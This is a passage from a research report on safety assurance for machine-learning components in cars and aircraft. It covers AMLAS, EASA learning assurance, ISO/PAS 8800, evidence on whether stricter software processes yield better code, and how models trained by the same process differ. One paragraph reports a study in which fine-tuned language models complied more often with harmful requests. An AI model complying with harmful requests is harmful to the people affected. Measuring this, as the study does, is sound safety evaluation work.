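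In model verification, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers take the model, the safety requirements and the hidden data, and carry out at least one verification activity for every requirement. Most of these activities will be tests. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues describe adding artificial fog until the score falls below 0.90, then comparing that amount of fog with the amount the car is expected to meet in normal use.

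Mathematical proof can supplement the tests, but many networks used in industry are too large for current techniques. A proof may also cover the wrong property. For example, proving that a network gives the same answer when every pixel changes by less than 0.06 reveals little about how it performs in rain. The stage ends with verification results and a log of why the testers chose these tests and how they kept the data hidden.

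**Deployment.** In the last stage, engineers put the model into the vehicle. They list the assumptions behind the earlier work, compare them with the actual hardware and software, and test the integrated system. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software library, which stores the model's weights less precisely. The model in the car differs slightly from the one that passed verification, so the engineers repeat the verification on the car's hardware.

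AMLAS also requires a plan for handling the errors that remain. In one of its examples, a pedestrian detector with an accuracy requirement of 80% processes a series of frames, and the car acts on the majority result. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. If whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame hides her in all five, accuracy stays at 80%.

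Monitoring continues after release. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for prostate cancer whose developers used AMLAS. During deployment, a hazard emerged that had not been identified during the design stages. The system could correctly classify a case as positive but mark too little of the tissue, so the team had to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis.

### Assurance claim points

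The AMLAS templates are diagrams in which broad claims branch into narrower ones and end in evidence. One claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements, and the branches below it lead to verification results. This claim refers to the data and the model, and small black squares beside them, called assurance claim points, mark where the argument needs further assurance. The team attaches one argument there that the data were good enough and another that the training process was appropriate.

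The verification results would still support the claim without the arguments at the assurance claim points, though a sceptical reader would trust the results less. But if the verification results were removed, nothing in the diagram would show that the model meets its requirements. The two kinds of evidence overlap somewhat, because the argument about training also includes the developers' own test results.

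AMLAS gives an example of why the attached arguments matter. In a study of eye disease, the same model made 30% fewer errors after researchers had three retinal specialists settle the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. If the model really did stay the same, the improvement came from the labels used to score it. An error rate is direct evidence, but its reliability depends on the quality of those labels.

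### EASA's learning assurance

Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* traces the term "learning assurance" to a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. EASA has since developed the concept in a series of papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (Level 2). EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

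Developers of conventional airborne software trace each piece of code back to a requirement. In a briefing for aviation regulators, EASA (2026) explained that this is hard when behaviour comes from data, and that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Under learning assurance, the assessor also examines the data and the learning process.

The work follows a W-shaped process, drawn as two Vs side by side. In the first V, engineers set the requirements, prepare the data, plan the training, train a model and verify the result. In the second, they convert the trained model into the version that will run on the aircraft, verify that version and check it against the requirements. They also check the data and the training independently before they finish. At the middle peak of the W, the model has passed its tests on the developers' computers,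 but engineers have not yet converted it into the version that will fly. Separating the two versions makes it harder to assume that test results for one apply to the other.

Process standards for machine learning depend on a clear account of where and how the component will operate. Three definitions are central to this account, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). The concept of operations describes how people will use the system. The operational domain sets out the operating conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain sets out those for the learned component. For a camera that helps a pilot find the runway, the conditions might include visibility, the angle of the sun and the types of runway. Engineers can then check whether the data cover those conditions, and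 assessors can ask for test results under each of them.

EASA began writing objectives before it had settled how applicants could show that they met them. It supported a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which it says aimed to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the project with European Union funding. They studied whether data are complete and representative, whether a model generalises to new inputs, and whether models and algorithms are robust. The last two questions concern the trained component as well as how its developers worked.

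EASA's suggested questions for regulators are similarly mixed. Some are about process, such as how a team selected and labelled its data. Others require direct evidence: how the team verified that the model performs its function well enough, and whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and borderline conditions.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses a gap between two existing standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera cannot detect a pedestrian in fog. Salay and Czarnecki found that a draft of ISO 21448 handled such limitations at the vehicle level and set no requirements for developing the software.

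ISO/PAS 8800 adds a separate safety lifecycle for the learned part of a vehicle. Developers derive requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, manage each data set from specification to maintenance, analyse how the AI system could cause harm, and verify and validate it. They also plan measures for the period after release and assess whether they can trust their development tools. An assurance argument brings the evidence together. The lifecycle resembles AMLAS and is connected to it, since Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the industry guidance their method has supported.

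The three frameworks divide the evidence in broadly the same way:

| Framework | Process evidence | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Reviews of requirements; data requirements, collection logs and data checks; log of training decisions; independence of the testers | Developers' test results; verification by test or proof; tests in the vehicle; monitoring in use |
| EASA's learning assurance | Definition of operating conditions; control of data collection and labelling; management of training; independent checks of data and training | Performance, generalisation and robustness of the trained model; verification of the version that will fly; monitoring in use |
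| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety management; derivation of requirements; management of data sets; confidence in development tools | Verification and validation of the AI system; observations after release |

### Whether any of them makes the substitution claim

All three frameworks adopt the support claim, and none lets process evidence replace direct evidence about the component as a whole. A team with flawless records but no test results could not complete the argument that any of them requires. The AMLAS guidance states that nobody can claim that the data alone guarantee a model that meets its safety requirements.

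EASA comes closer to allowing substitution for AI-based tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. In its 2026 briefing, EASA proposes that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such checks, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For example, a maintenance company that uses a tool to look for damage in X-ray images could have an inspector check every image independently, or it could qualify the tool and trust its results on images that nobody has checked. Qualification may include tests of the tool, so this is closer to the bolt maker's inference from measured bolts to unmeasured ones than to trust in process alone.

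For the component itself, process evidence matters most where test results are insufficient. The verification data in AMLAS deliberately over-represent difficult cases, so a detector that misses 7% of the pedestrians in these data will not necessarily miss 7% on the road, and may well do better. To draw any conclusion about performance on the road, an assessor has to know how the testers chose the images and whether the conditions they left out are important. Before the car is in use, only records and expert judgement can provide this information.

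Aviation has a harder version of this problem because its limits for catastrophic failures are far lower than any miss rate a team could measure on a set of images. EASA says assurance effort should grow with the safety risk, and Issue 02 adjusts its objectives accordingly, much as DO-178C does for conventional software. If tests show that a component fails less than once in 10,000 uses and the aircraft needs a much lower failure rate, either other parts of the system must make up the difference or someone must believe that extra rigour has done so. An assessor who accepts that extra rigour is enough is relying on a limited form of the substitution claim, even if there are also extensive test results.

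The frameworks give little guidance on how much evidence is enough. AMLAS repeatedly requires a team to show that its data, training and tests are "sufficient", and to justify that judgement. It has no formula for how many tests a good process record could replace, or how many more a poor one should require. This flexibility is reasonable for a method that has to serve both hospitals and car makers, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether the evidence in the same safety case is sufficient.

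There is also little evidence yet about what following such a process achieves. Teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a wildfire alert system and the SMIRK pedestrian detector. Paterson and colleagues cite these as evidence that the method is applicable, and they are running further case studies to assess how feasible it is and how well it produces a clear safety case. Such studies can show that engineers are able to follow AMLAS, but not that the resulting components fail less often than others. Paterson and colleagues also list as an open question how to justify the four data requirements from a safety perspective. Until someone answers that question, a team can prove that its data are balanced without knowing how much safer the balance makes its detector.

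### The position in October 2026

EASA is moving from guidance to rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents them as a response to the European Union's AI Act and as the basis of a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02 of the concept paper. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the regulations for particular parts of aviation.

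Issue 03 of the concept paper, which is still a proposal, appeared on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where a system may operate with no person present. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and called it the last concept paper in its current plan.

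The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on machine learning in aviation since 2019. Its main document will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September 2025 on a draft titled "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". The title alone does not show that the committee accepts the claim that a good process can replace direct evidence, since DO-178C is also a process standard and requires extensive testing.

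SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee in August 2025, set June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out in June 2026, still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. It is unclear whether the committee has published it since then. EUROCAE's *WG-114* work programme gives June 2027 as the target for two further reports, one of supporting information and one on how the standard should deal with reinforcement learning.

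Regulators have acknowledged that the existing rules leave a gap. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds the current European specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. In Europe, companies seeking approval before the new rules are complete can use EASA's concept paper to prepare, and EASA may apply parts of it through project-specific conditions.

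## Whether stricter processes have gone with better conventional software

The process standards for learned components are too new to have much of a track record. There is more evidence about conventional software, because engineers have been grading its development processes since the late 1980s and some have compared the grades with the defects in the software. This evidence comes mainly from one supplier of business software and from avionics.

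### Thirty products from one company

Several of the main studies use the five levels of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 products from a major IT firm and found that higher maturity went with higher quality. Mature processes themselves took more effort, but the improvement in quality saved more effort than the processes added.

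A conference paper, Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998), in *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, sets out the method for what appear to be the same 30 products. One division of the firm developed them between 1984 and 1996 as parts of a planning system of 3.5 million lines. The researchers counted the defects that the developers found before handing a product over, and then those that the customer found before accepting it. They fitted an equation of this form to the first count:

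ln(quality) = a + b × ln(maturity) + c × ln(size) + d × ln(complexity) + error

For products of equal size and complexity, a 1% rise in maturity goes with a change of about b% in quality. The equation treats the CMM levels as quantities, though nothing in their definition supports doing arithmetic with them. Moving from level 1 to level 2 therefore doubles maturity, as does moving from level 2 to level 4.

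Higher maturity went with significantly better quality in the developers' own tests. Maturity seemed to be linked to the customer's results through that earlier quality, which led the researchers to conclude that a team cannot add quality to a product by testing it at the end. Each round of process improvement brought a smaller gain than the one before. The 1998 paper establishes the direction of the relationship but not its size, because it gives neither a value for b nor the amount of variation in quality that the equation leaves unexplained.

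The number of defects found also depends on how hard people look, so a low count may reflect a good product or careless testing. The customer's separate tests give some protection against this, but they stopped at acceptance, before the software was in use.

### How severe the defects were

In a later study, *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) analysed 7,545 defects in an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code, which one company built for one customer over twenty years. The developers and the customer found 6,190 defects before acceptance, and users found 1,355 afterwards. Over the same period the company rose from CMM level 1 to level 5, though it slipped from level 3 to level 2 in one year.

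The researchers estimated the probability that a defect, once found, would be severe, given the maturity level at which the team had developed that part of the system. They counted a defect as severe if it made the software crash or stopped one of its functions from working, as about 60% of the defects did. They controlled for size, complexity and the ambiguity of the requirements. For defects found in use, they also controlled for the share of severe defects during development.

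For an average project, each extra level went with a fall of about 2.7 percentage points in the severe share of defects found during development, and of about 14 points in the share found in use. The model's predictions for the lowest and highest levels show how much depended on complexity:

| When the defect was found | Complexity of the project | Severe share at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
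|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Low | 61% | 60% |
| Development | Average | 64% | 53% |
| Development | High | 66% | 45% |
| Use | Low | 77% | 37% |
| Use | Average | 80% | 26% |
| Use | High | 83% | 17% |

The figures for defects found in use are striking, but the statistical significance of those for defects found during development depends on how the data were analysed. The effect of maturity on development defects was not significant at the usual 5% level until the researchers let it vary with the type of project. The p-value was then 0.032 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above 5%.

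Maturity also leaves most of the variation in defect severity unexplained. The simple correlation between maturity and severity was −0.009 for development defects and −0.15 for defects found in use. Squaring these shows that maturity by itself accounts for less than 0.01% of the variation in the first case and about 2% in the second. Low figures are normal when the outcome is whether a single defect is severe, and a factor can still noticeably change the share of defects that are severe. But the maturity level alone is a poor predictor of whether the next defect will be severe.

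The 7,545 defects are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all the defects in one product share a single maturity score. Harter and colleagues give an average of 50 severe development defects per product, which implies that the study in effect compares roughly 70 products, all made by one organisation. An advantage of studying one organisation is that the programming language, hiring policies and management structure stayed the same. The researchers also checked team size, experience and turnover, and found that none made a significant difference.

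They also measured the share of defects that were severe, not the number of severe defects. If a team cut its defects from 100 to 50 and its severe defects from 60 to 30, its users would face half as many severe defects, but the share would stay at 60%.

The predicted share of development defects that were severe fell from 64% at level 1 to 47% at level 5 when requirements were clear, but only from 63% to 59% when they were ambiguous. Defects found in use showed no such difference. A pedestrian detector has no complete specification, so if the pattern in development defects carries over to machine learning, a mature process may do less for the detector than for a stock-control program.

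### Evidence from other companies

The studies described so far may all concern the same organisation. Harter and Slaughter used 12 years of records from an IT company's systems integration division, and the 1998 and 2011 papers also describe their research site as such a division. If it was the same division each time, these papers are one long case history and do not independently confirm each other.

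Harter and colleagues' study of severity reports that Hewlett-Packard set out to cut both its post-release defects per line and its critical and serious defects tenfold in five years. After nine years, defects per line had fallen sixfold, but critical and serious defects had fallen only 2.5-fold. If the amount of code had stayed constant, the severe share of defects would have more than doubled, the opposite of what happened in the inventory system. But the first figure is defects per line, while the second seems to be a total count. If the company's code had grown 2.4 times over those years, severe defects per line would also have fallen sixfold.

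Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects in four organisations, and found that most of the factors previously thought to influence effort, quality and development time had less effect at level 5. Because all the projects were at level 5, the data cannot show whether they turned out better than projects at level 2 or 3.

Harter and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents credited process improvement with significant reductions in defects, but people who have spent years on an improvement programme are not neutral judges of it. Shah, Morisio and Torchiano wrote in *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density* (2012) that only limited empirical work supported the common assumption that a more structured process delivers a better product, so they compared process and delivered defects across 61 projects.

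### What analysts found in avionics code

Safety engineers rarely use the CMM to decide how rigorous development should be. In aviation they use software levels, the highest of which is Level A. In 2003 Andy German, of the British defence technology company QinetiQ, reported on static analysis (examining code without running it) of military avionics, including software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. His comparison of Level A and Level B code, which Daniels (2014) highlights in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies.

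This is weaker evidence against the standard than it may appear. German did not publish the two rates or the amount of code they were based on, and a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The two levels are also similar. By Rushby's count, DO-178B applies 66 objectives to Level A and 65 to Level B. Level A mainly adds more independent checking and a demanding form of test coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Comparing Level A with Level D, which has 28 objectives, would reveal more about the value of rigour.

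However, German also reports that the analysts found surprising amounts of dead code (code that can never run) in software developed to both levels. Rushby explains that the extra coverage at Level A can expose such code, because testers derive the tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the program the tests reach. If dead code survived at Level A, either the teams had not applied the technique well or it had not achieved one of its purposes, and a record that the tests had taken place would not have revealed either problem.

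Programming languages, by contrast, differed widely:

| Language | Lines per anomaly, worst case | Lines per anomaly, average |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 6 to 38 |
| Pascal | 6 | 20 |
| Ada | 20 | 40 |
| SPARK | not given | 250 |

SPARK is a restricted version of Ada, designed so that tools can prove properties of a program. On these figures, it had about 7 to 40 times as many lines of code per anomaly as average C. This suggests that the choice of language may matter more than the step from Level B to Level A. That choice is part of the development process, so the result does not show that process is irrelevant.

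An anomaly is something in the code that an analyst judges wrong or suspect, such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value, or a calculation that does not match its specification. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share held for SPARK, its rate of 4 anomalies per thousand lines would mean one safety-related anomaly per 25,000 lines. Even a safety-related anomaly causes no harm until the aircraft meets the conditions that trigger it, so anomaly rates do not measure how often the software fails.

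Static analysis also doesn't check whether the requirements are safe. Analysts can show that code departs from its specification, but code that correctly implements a dangerous specification produces no anomaly. Comparisons between languages have a further weakness, because SPARK's tools let developers remove many anomalies before an outside analyst examines the code. That is a real benefit of the language, but it may make SPARK code look better when judged by anomalies than it would if judged by failures in flight.

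### The safety record of airliners

Passengers care about whether software causes crashes, and anomalies are only a stand-in for that. The crash record looked excellent. Daniels wrote in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service worldwide and that nobody had ascribed a hull loss (the destruction of an aircraft) in passenger service to software failure. Rushby had said something similar about crashes a few years earlier. He added that software had made flying safer by enabling warning systems that have largely stopped pilots from flying sound aircraft into the ground, which used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

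Such a record reflects many hours of flight. If 22,000 jets each flew 3,000 hours a year, the rate Rushby assumes in a worked example, they would log 66 million hours annually. Some of these jets carry software that predates DO-178B, which appeared in 1992, but the record is still good evidence that software failures seldom destroy airliners.

The safety record is much poorer evidence about the standard. Practically every airliner maker follows DO-178B or a close relative, so there is no fleet built to a looser standard for comparison, and nobody can observe whether safety varies with the process. Daniels calls the record "a comforting and surprising result" but points out that no public data show the defect rate that Level A achieves, how the five levels differ, or what any one objective contributes.

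Rushby thinks the standard probably works, but he lists other possible reasons for the safety record. Aviation authorities investigate every accident and apply the lessons. New generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart and resemble their predecessors. Only a few companies make the systems, and most have long experience. Daniels adds that pilots can compensate for software failures. When a unit supplying air and motion data failed on a Boeing 777 and upset the aircraft in flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. A record of no crashes can therefore include software failures that crews handled.

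### The 737 MAX and the meaning of "software failure"

Two accidents have since called the record into question. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew lost control.

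Engineers disagree about whether to call this a software failure. On the narrow view, software fails when it departs from its requirements, and MCAS did what its requirements specified. Before anyone wrote the code, people had mistakenly decided to rely on a single sensor and made wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. This view fits the purpose of DO-178B, which Daniels describes as ensuring that software correctly implements the requirements allocated to it.

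On the broad view, software fails when its behaviour endangers the aircraft, even if it meets its requirements. Rushby's account of hazard analysis for a whole aircraft gives this view some support, because engineers doing that analysis count malfunction and unintended function as failures, as well as loss of function. Supporters can also point out that Boeing's remedy included new software that compares two sensors. Defenders of the narrow view would answer that Boeing had to change the requirement first, and that the programmers then implemented the new requirement as faithfully as the old one.

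The two sides can agree on every fact about the crashes but differ over whether the safety record should count accidents caused by unsafe requirements, or only those caused by code that fails to meet its requirements. Daniels's claim already relied on the narrower definition. Citing a compendium of computer-related incidents, he observed that in most of them the software had correctly implemented requirements that proved unsafe in unforeseen circumstances, as when a Lufthansa A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The 737 MAX accidents leave the record intact under this definition, and DO-178B still appears to be good at producing code that matches its requirements. If accidents caused by unsafe requirements also count, the record ended in 2018 at the latest.

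The narrow definition is fair to the programmers and right for judging a standard that covers only their work. A regulator deciding whether to allow an aircraft to fly needs the broad definition, as does anyone who wants to extend the aviation record to learned components. Much of what DO-178B seems to achieve is a close match between code and detailed requirements, and a pedestrian detector has no detailed requirements for its code to match.

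### Why the evidence is so thin

The shortage of outcome data is partly due to how people write standards. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) reported that they had come across more than 250 software engineering standards, searched the literature and run a few studies of company standards. They considered a standard effective if using it properly improves the resulting software at a reasonable cost, and they found no evidence that any existing standard met this test.

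A lack of evidence that standards work does not show that they are useless, and Fenton and Neil did not claim that it does. They were more concerned that most standards made it impossible to answer the question. Many requirements were too imprecise for an assessor to determine objectively whether a team had met them, so researchers could not separate compliant projects from others to compare them. The standards also did not predict what risks or benefits would follow from compliance, which left researchers with no forecast to check against results.

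Fenton and Neil also complained that standards committees recommended techniques nobody had validated and tried to cover all of development in one document, so many of the requirements would be irrelevant to a given project. Their main complaint was that the standards concentrated on process and almost entirely neglected the product. They accepted that process standards work in industries such as car manufacturing, where a factory repeatedly makes the same standardised product, but they saw no guarantee that a good process would yield good software. One of their main examples was a draft of the industrial standard IEC 61508.

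Their verdict is nearly thirty years old, and the CMM studies partly answer it, because outside assessors can grade an organisation and researchers can then look at its defects. The verdict holds up better for safety standards. Sixteen years after it, Daniels still found no public data on the effectiveness of DO-178B. He doubted that industry would release its service histories, or even that it had compiled them.

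### How large and how consistent the association is

Stricter processes have tended to go with better conventional software, but the size of the association ranges from undetectable to large. It was largest where the processes differed most, across CMM levels 1 to 5, and German could not detect it between two aviation levels that are almost the same. The shrinking gains in the 1998 study fit this pattern. Most of the benefit may come from moving a disorganised team to an orderly process, and much less from making an orderly process stricter. If so, evidence that basic discipline helps would do little to support the fine distinctions at the top of the integrity scales, where the consequences of failure are worst.

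The measures also differ too much to combine. Researchers have measured defects before release, the share of defects that were severe, anomalies in code, and aircraft lost. A process could improve one of these without improving the others. None of the studies compared how often finished software from strict and loose processes failed in operation, which is the figure a safety case needs.

The clearest numerical results probably come from one division of one company. Its software improved as its maturity level rose, but over those twenty years the division also gained new tools, faster computers and a much better knowledge of its customer's business.

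## How much models from the same process differ

A team that trains a pedestrian detector twice with the same data, code and settings usually gets two different detectors, whereas compiling the same source code twice gives, for practical purposes, the same program. The process evidence is identical for both detectors, because the same staff held the same reviews and kept the same data logs. An assessor with no other evidence must give both detectors the same verdict, even if one misses twice as many pedestrians as the other.

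When researchers repeat the same training process and compare the resulting models, the models often score nearly the same on the usual test but handle unusual inputs very differently.

### Where variation enters a training run

Training starts with random weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and uses the examples in a shuffled order. The starting weights and the order both depend on a random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Researchers who want a second model from the same process usually change only the seed.

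Data sampling is another source of variation. A team that photographed the same streets in a different month would follow the same procedure but train on different images. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of sampling from that of the seed. The researchers retrained each type of model 100 times on different samples of the data, and 100 times on fixed data with different seeds. In both experiments, they compared the models' predicted risks for the same 10,000 cases.

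Hardware matters because computers round numbers, and processors working in parallel may add them in a different order. The effect on overall scores seems to be small. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) deliberately disturbed the arithmetic while training a network that labels regions in brain scans, and the resulting models performed about as well as the original. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained one model on four processors and two more models, with new seeds, on two processors each. The first model's share of programming problems solved at the first attempt differed from the average of the other two by at most 0.15 percentage points.

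The developers also have to choose a final model. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) note that engineers often select the type of model based partly on personal experience. Two teams could therefore follow the same written process and choose different models.

Choosing the best of many training runs may achieve little. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), a researcher trained the smaller version of the language model BERT 1,000 times on one task. The 15% of models with the best scores on one data set averaged only 0.09% better than the rest on another.

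A team can remove most of this randomness by fixing the seed and the hardware settings, so that anyone who repeats the training gets the same model. This helps an auditor check the records. But if the original seed produced a bad detector, repeating the run will produce the same bad detector.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration uses BERT, which Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, which means they trained each one further, to decide whether one sentence implies another. Every copy started with the same BERT weights and learned from the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer differed.

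On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the 9,815 questions. There were 6,526 questions that every copy answered correctly and 526 that every copy answered incorrectly.

McCoy and colleagues then used a diagnostic test designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

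| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | Below 0.5 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Misleading passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The second and third rows illustrate the usual argument for testing every model separately. The last row shows a different problem, because the process produced models that were very consistent but all bad at handling misleading passives. An example of the error is inferring "The student stopped the doctor" from "The student was stopped by the doctor".

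The overall results are less extreme than these rows. The diagnostic test has six main categories, and the copies were reasonably consistent on five of them. McCoy and colleagues focused on the sixth because it varied most. A range across 100 copies depends only on the two most extreme ones, but the standard deviation was 17 points, so the rest were spread out too.

The copies had apparently learned different ways to do the task. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who divided the copies into those that relied on the word-matching shortcut and those that used grammar. Grouping the copies by their weights alone gave nearly the same division. The two groups lay in separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them.

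### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may still behave differently on other data. Nothing in the procedure selects for the model developers would want, so which one it returns is arbitrary.

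Underspecification causes defects that differ between models from the same process, unlike the more familiar problem of misleading training data. If surgeons draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, a model that treats ink as a sign of cancer will score well in training and fail on unmarked skin. One would expect every model from that procedure to have the same defect, so testing one would reveal it in all of them. With underspecification, a good result for one model gives much less assurance about the next.

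To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed. They compared the spread of scores on the standard test with the spread on stress tests, which measure behaviour that matters in use but is not covered by the standard test.

For the vision example, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. On the standard ImageNet test, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, roughly 24 times as large. The copies varied much less on other changes, such as altered brightness, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

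The standard score was not a reliable guide to which copies would perform best on damaged images either. Its correlations with accuracy on those images were weak, and every confidence interval included zero. If a buyer required at least 20% accuracy on pixelated images, about 45% of the copies would pass, assuming the scores were normally distributed. The buyer would have little idea which ones without testing them.

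Training on far more images reduced the differences between models but did not remove them. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had been pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. The copies averaged 55.5% accuracy on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On images with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

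The medical example was a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The researchers produced ten versions with different seeds and tested them on pictures from four types of camera that appeared in the training data and a fifth that did not. The versions' ability to separate diseased from healthy eyes varied more on the fifth camera. Scores on that test were likely to be noisier because it had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference was still significant after the researchers allowed for this (p = 0.007).

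Two of the ten versions estimated the risk of disease with almost the same accuracy on the four familiar cameras but behaved very differently on the fifth. If two hospitals each used one of these versions and later bought the same new type of camera, one might have trouble and the other none, even though both versions would have the same training records.

A second medical study, of skin conditions, is much weaker evidence. Ten models seemed to vary more in accuracy within particular skin types than overall. For three of the four types tested, chance could explain the extra variation. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, but four independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

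### Variation in recent models

Since BERT and ResNet-50, developers have trained much larger models on much more data. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find large differences between runs, though the size of the differences depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 complete training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent between runs of the same size. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training error. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in medicine. Models whose overall performance was statistically indistinguishable gave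 different predictions for the same patients.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a direct measurement of a safety property. The researchers fine-tuned language models five times on the same data with different seeds and scored how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 for one seed and 0.82 for another, but fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every case. Someone who knew only that a model had been fine-tuned could therefore have predicted that it would become more harmful, but not exactly how harmful it would be.

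*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a model three times to reason in Greek. All three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, and the length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of questions that a version never answered in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. A team that monitored only language and length would have thought the process was tightly controlled.

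| Models | Runs | A steady measure | A variable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 100 | Standard test: 83.6% to 84.8% | Swapped sentences: 0% to 66.2% |
| ResNet-50 (D'Amour and colleagues) | 50 | Standard test: standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Reasoning in Greek (2026) | 3 | Reasoning in Greek: 100% each time | No answer in the requested form: 3% to 41% |

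For each row, a control chart of the steady measure would correctly show a stable process for that measure, but it would not show the variation in the other. This is a problem for safety assessors because teams usually monitor the measure they trained the model to improve, and training tends to make that measure similar from run to run.

Models from the same process can also differ in how much can be proved about them. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often a proof can guarantee that small changes to an input will not change a model's answer. Across ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8%, with a gap of 83% between the best and worst models. The researchers contrast this with an earlier result for ImageNet accuracy, where the standard deviation was 0.1%. That result comes from different models, so it does not show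 that these ten had similar accuracy. The variation across seeds still suggests that a team that retrains a network should not assume the old proof results roughly hold.

Object detectors, the closest relatives of a pedestrian detector, give mixed results:

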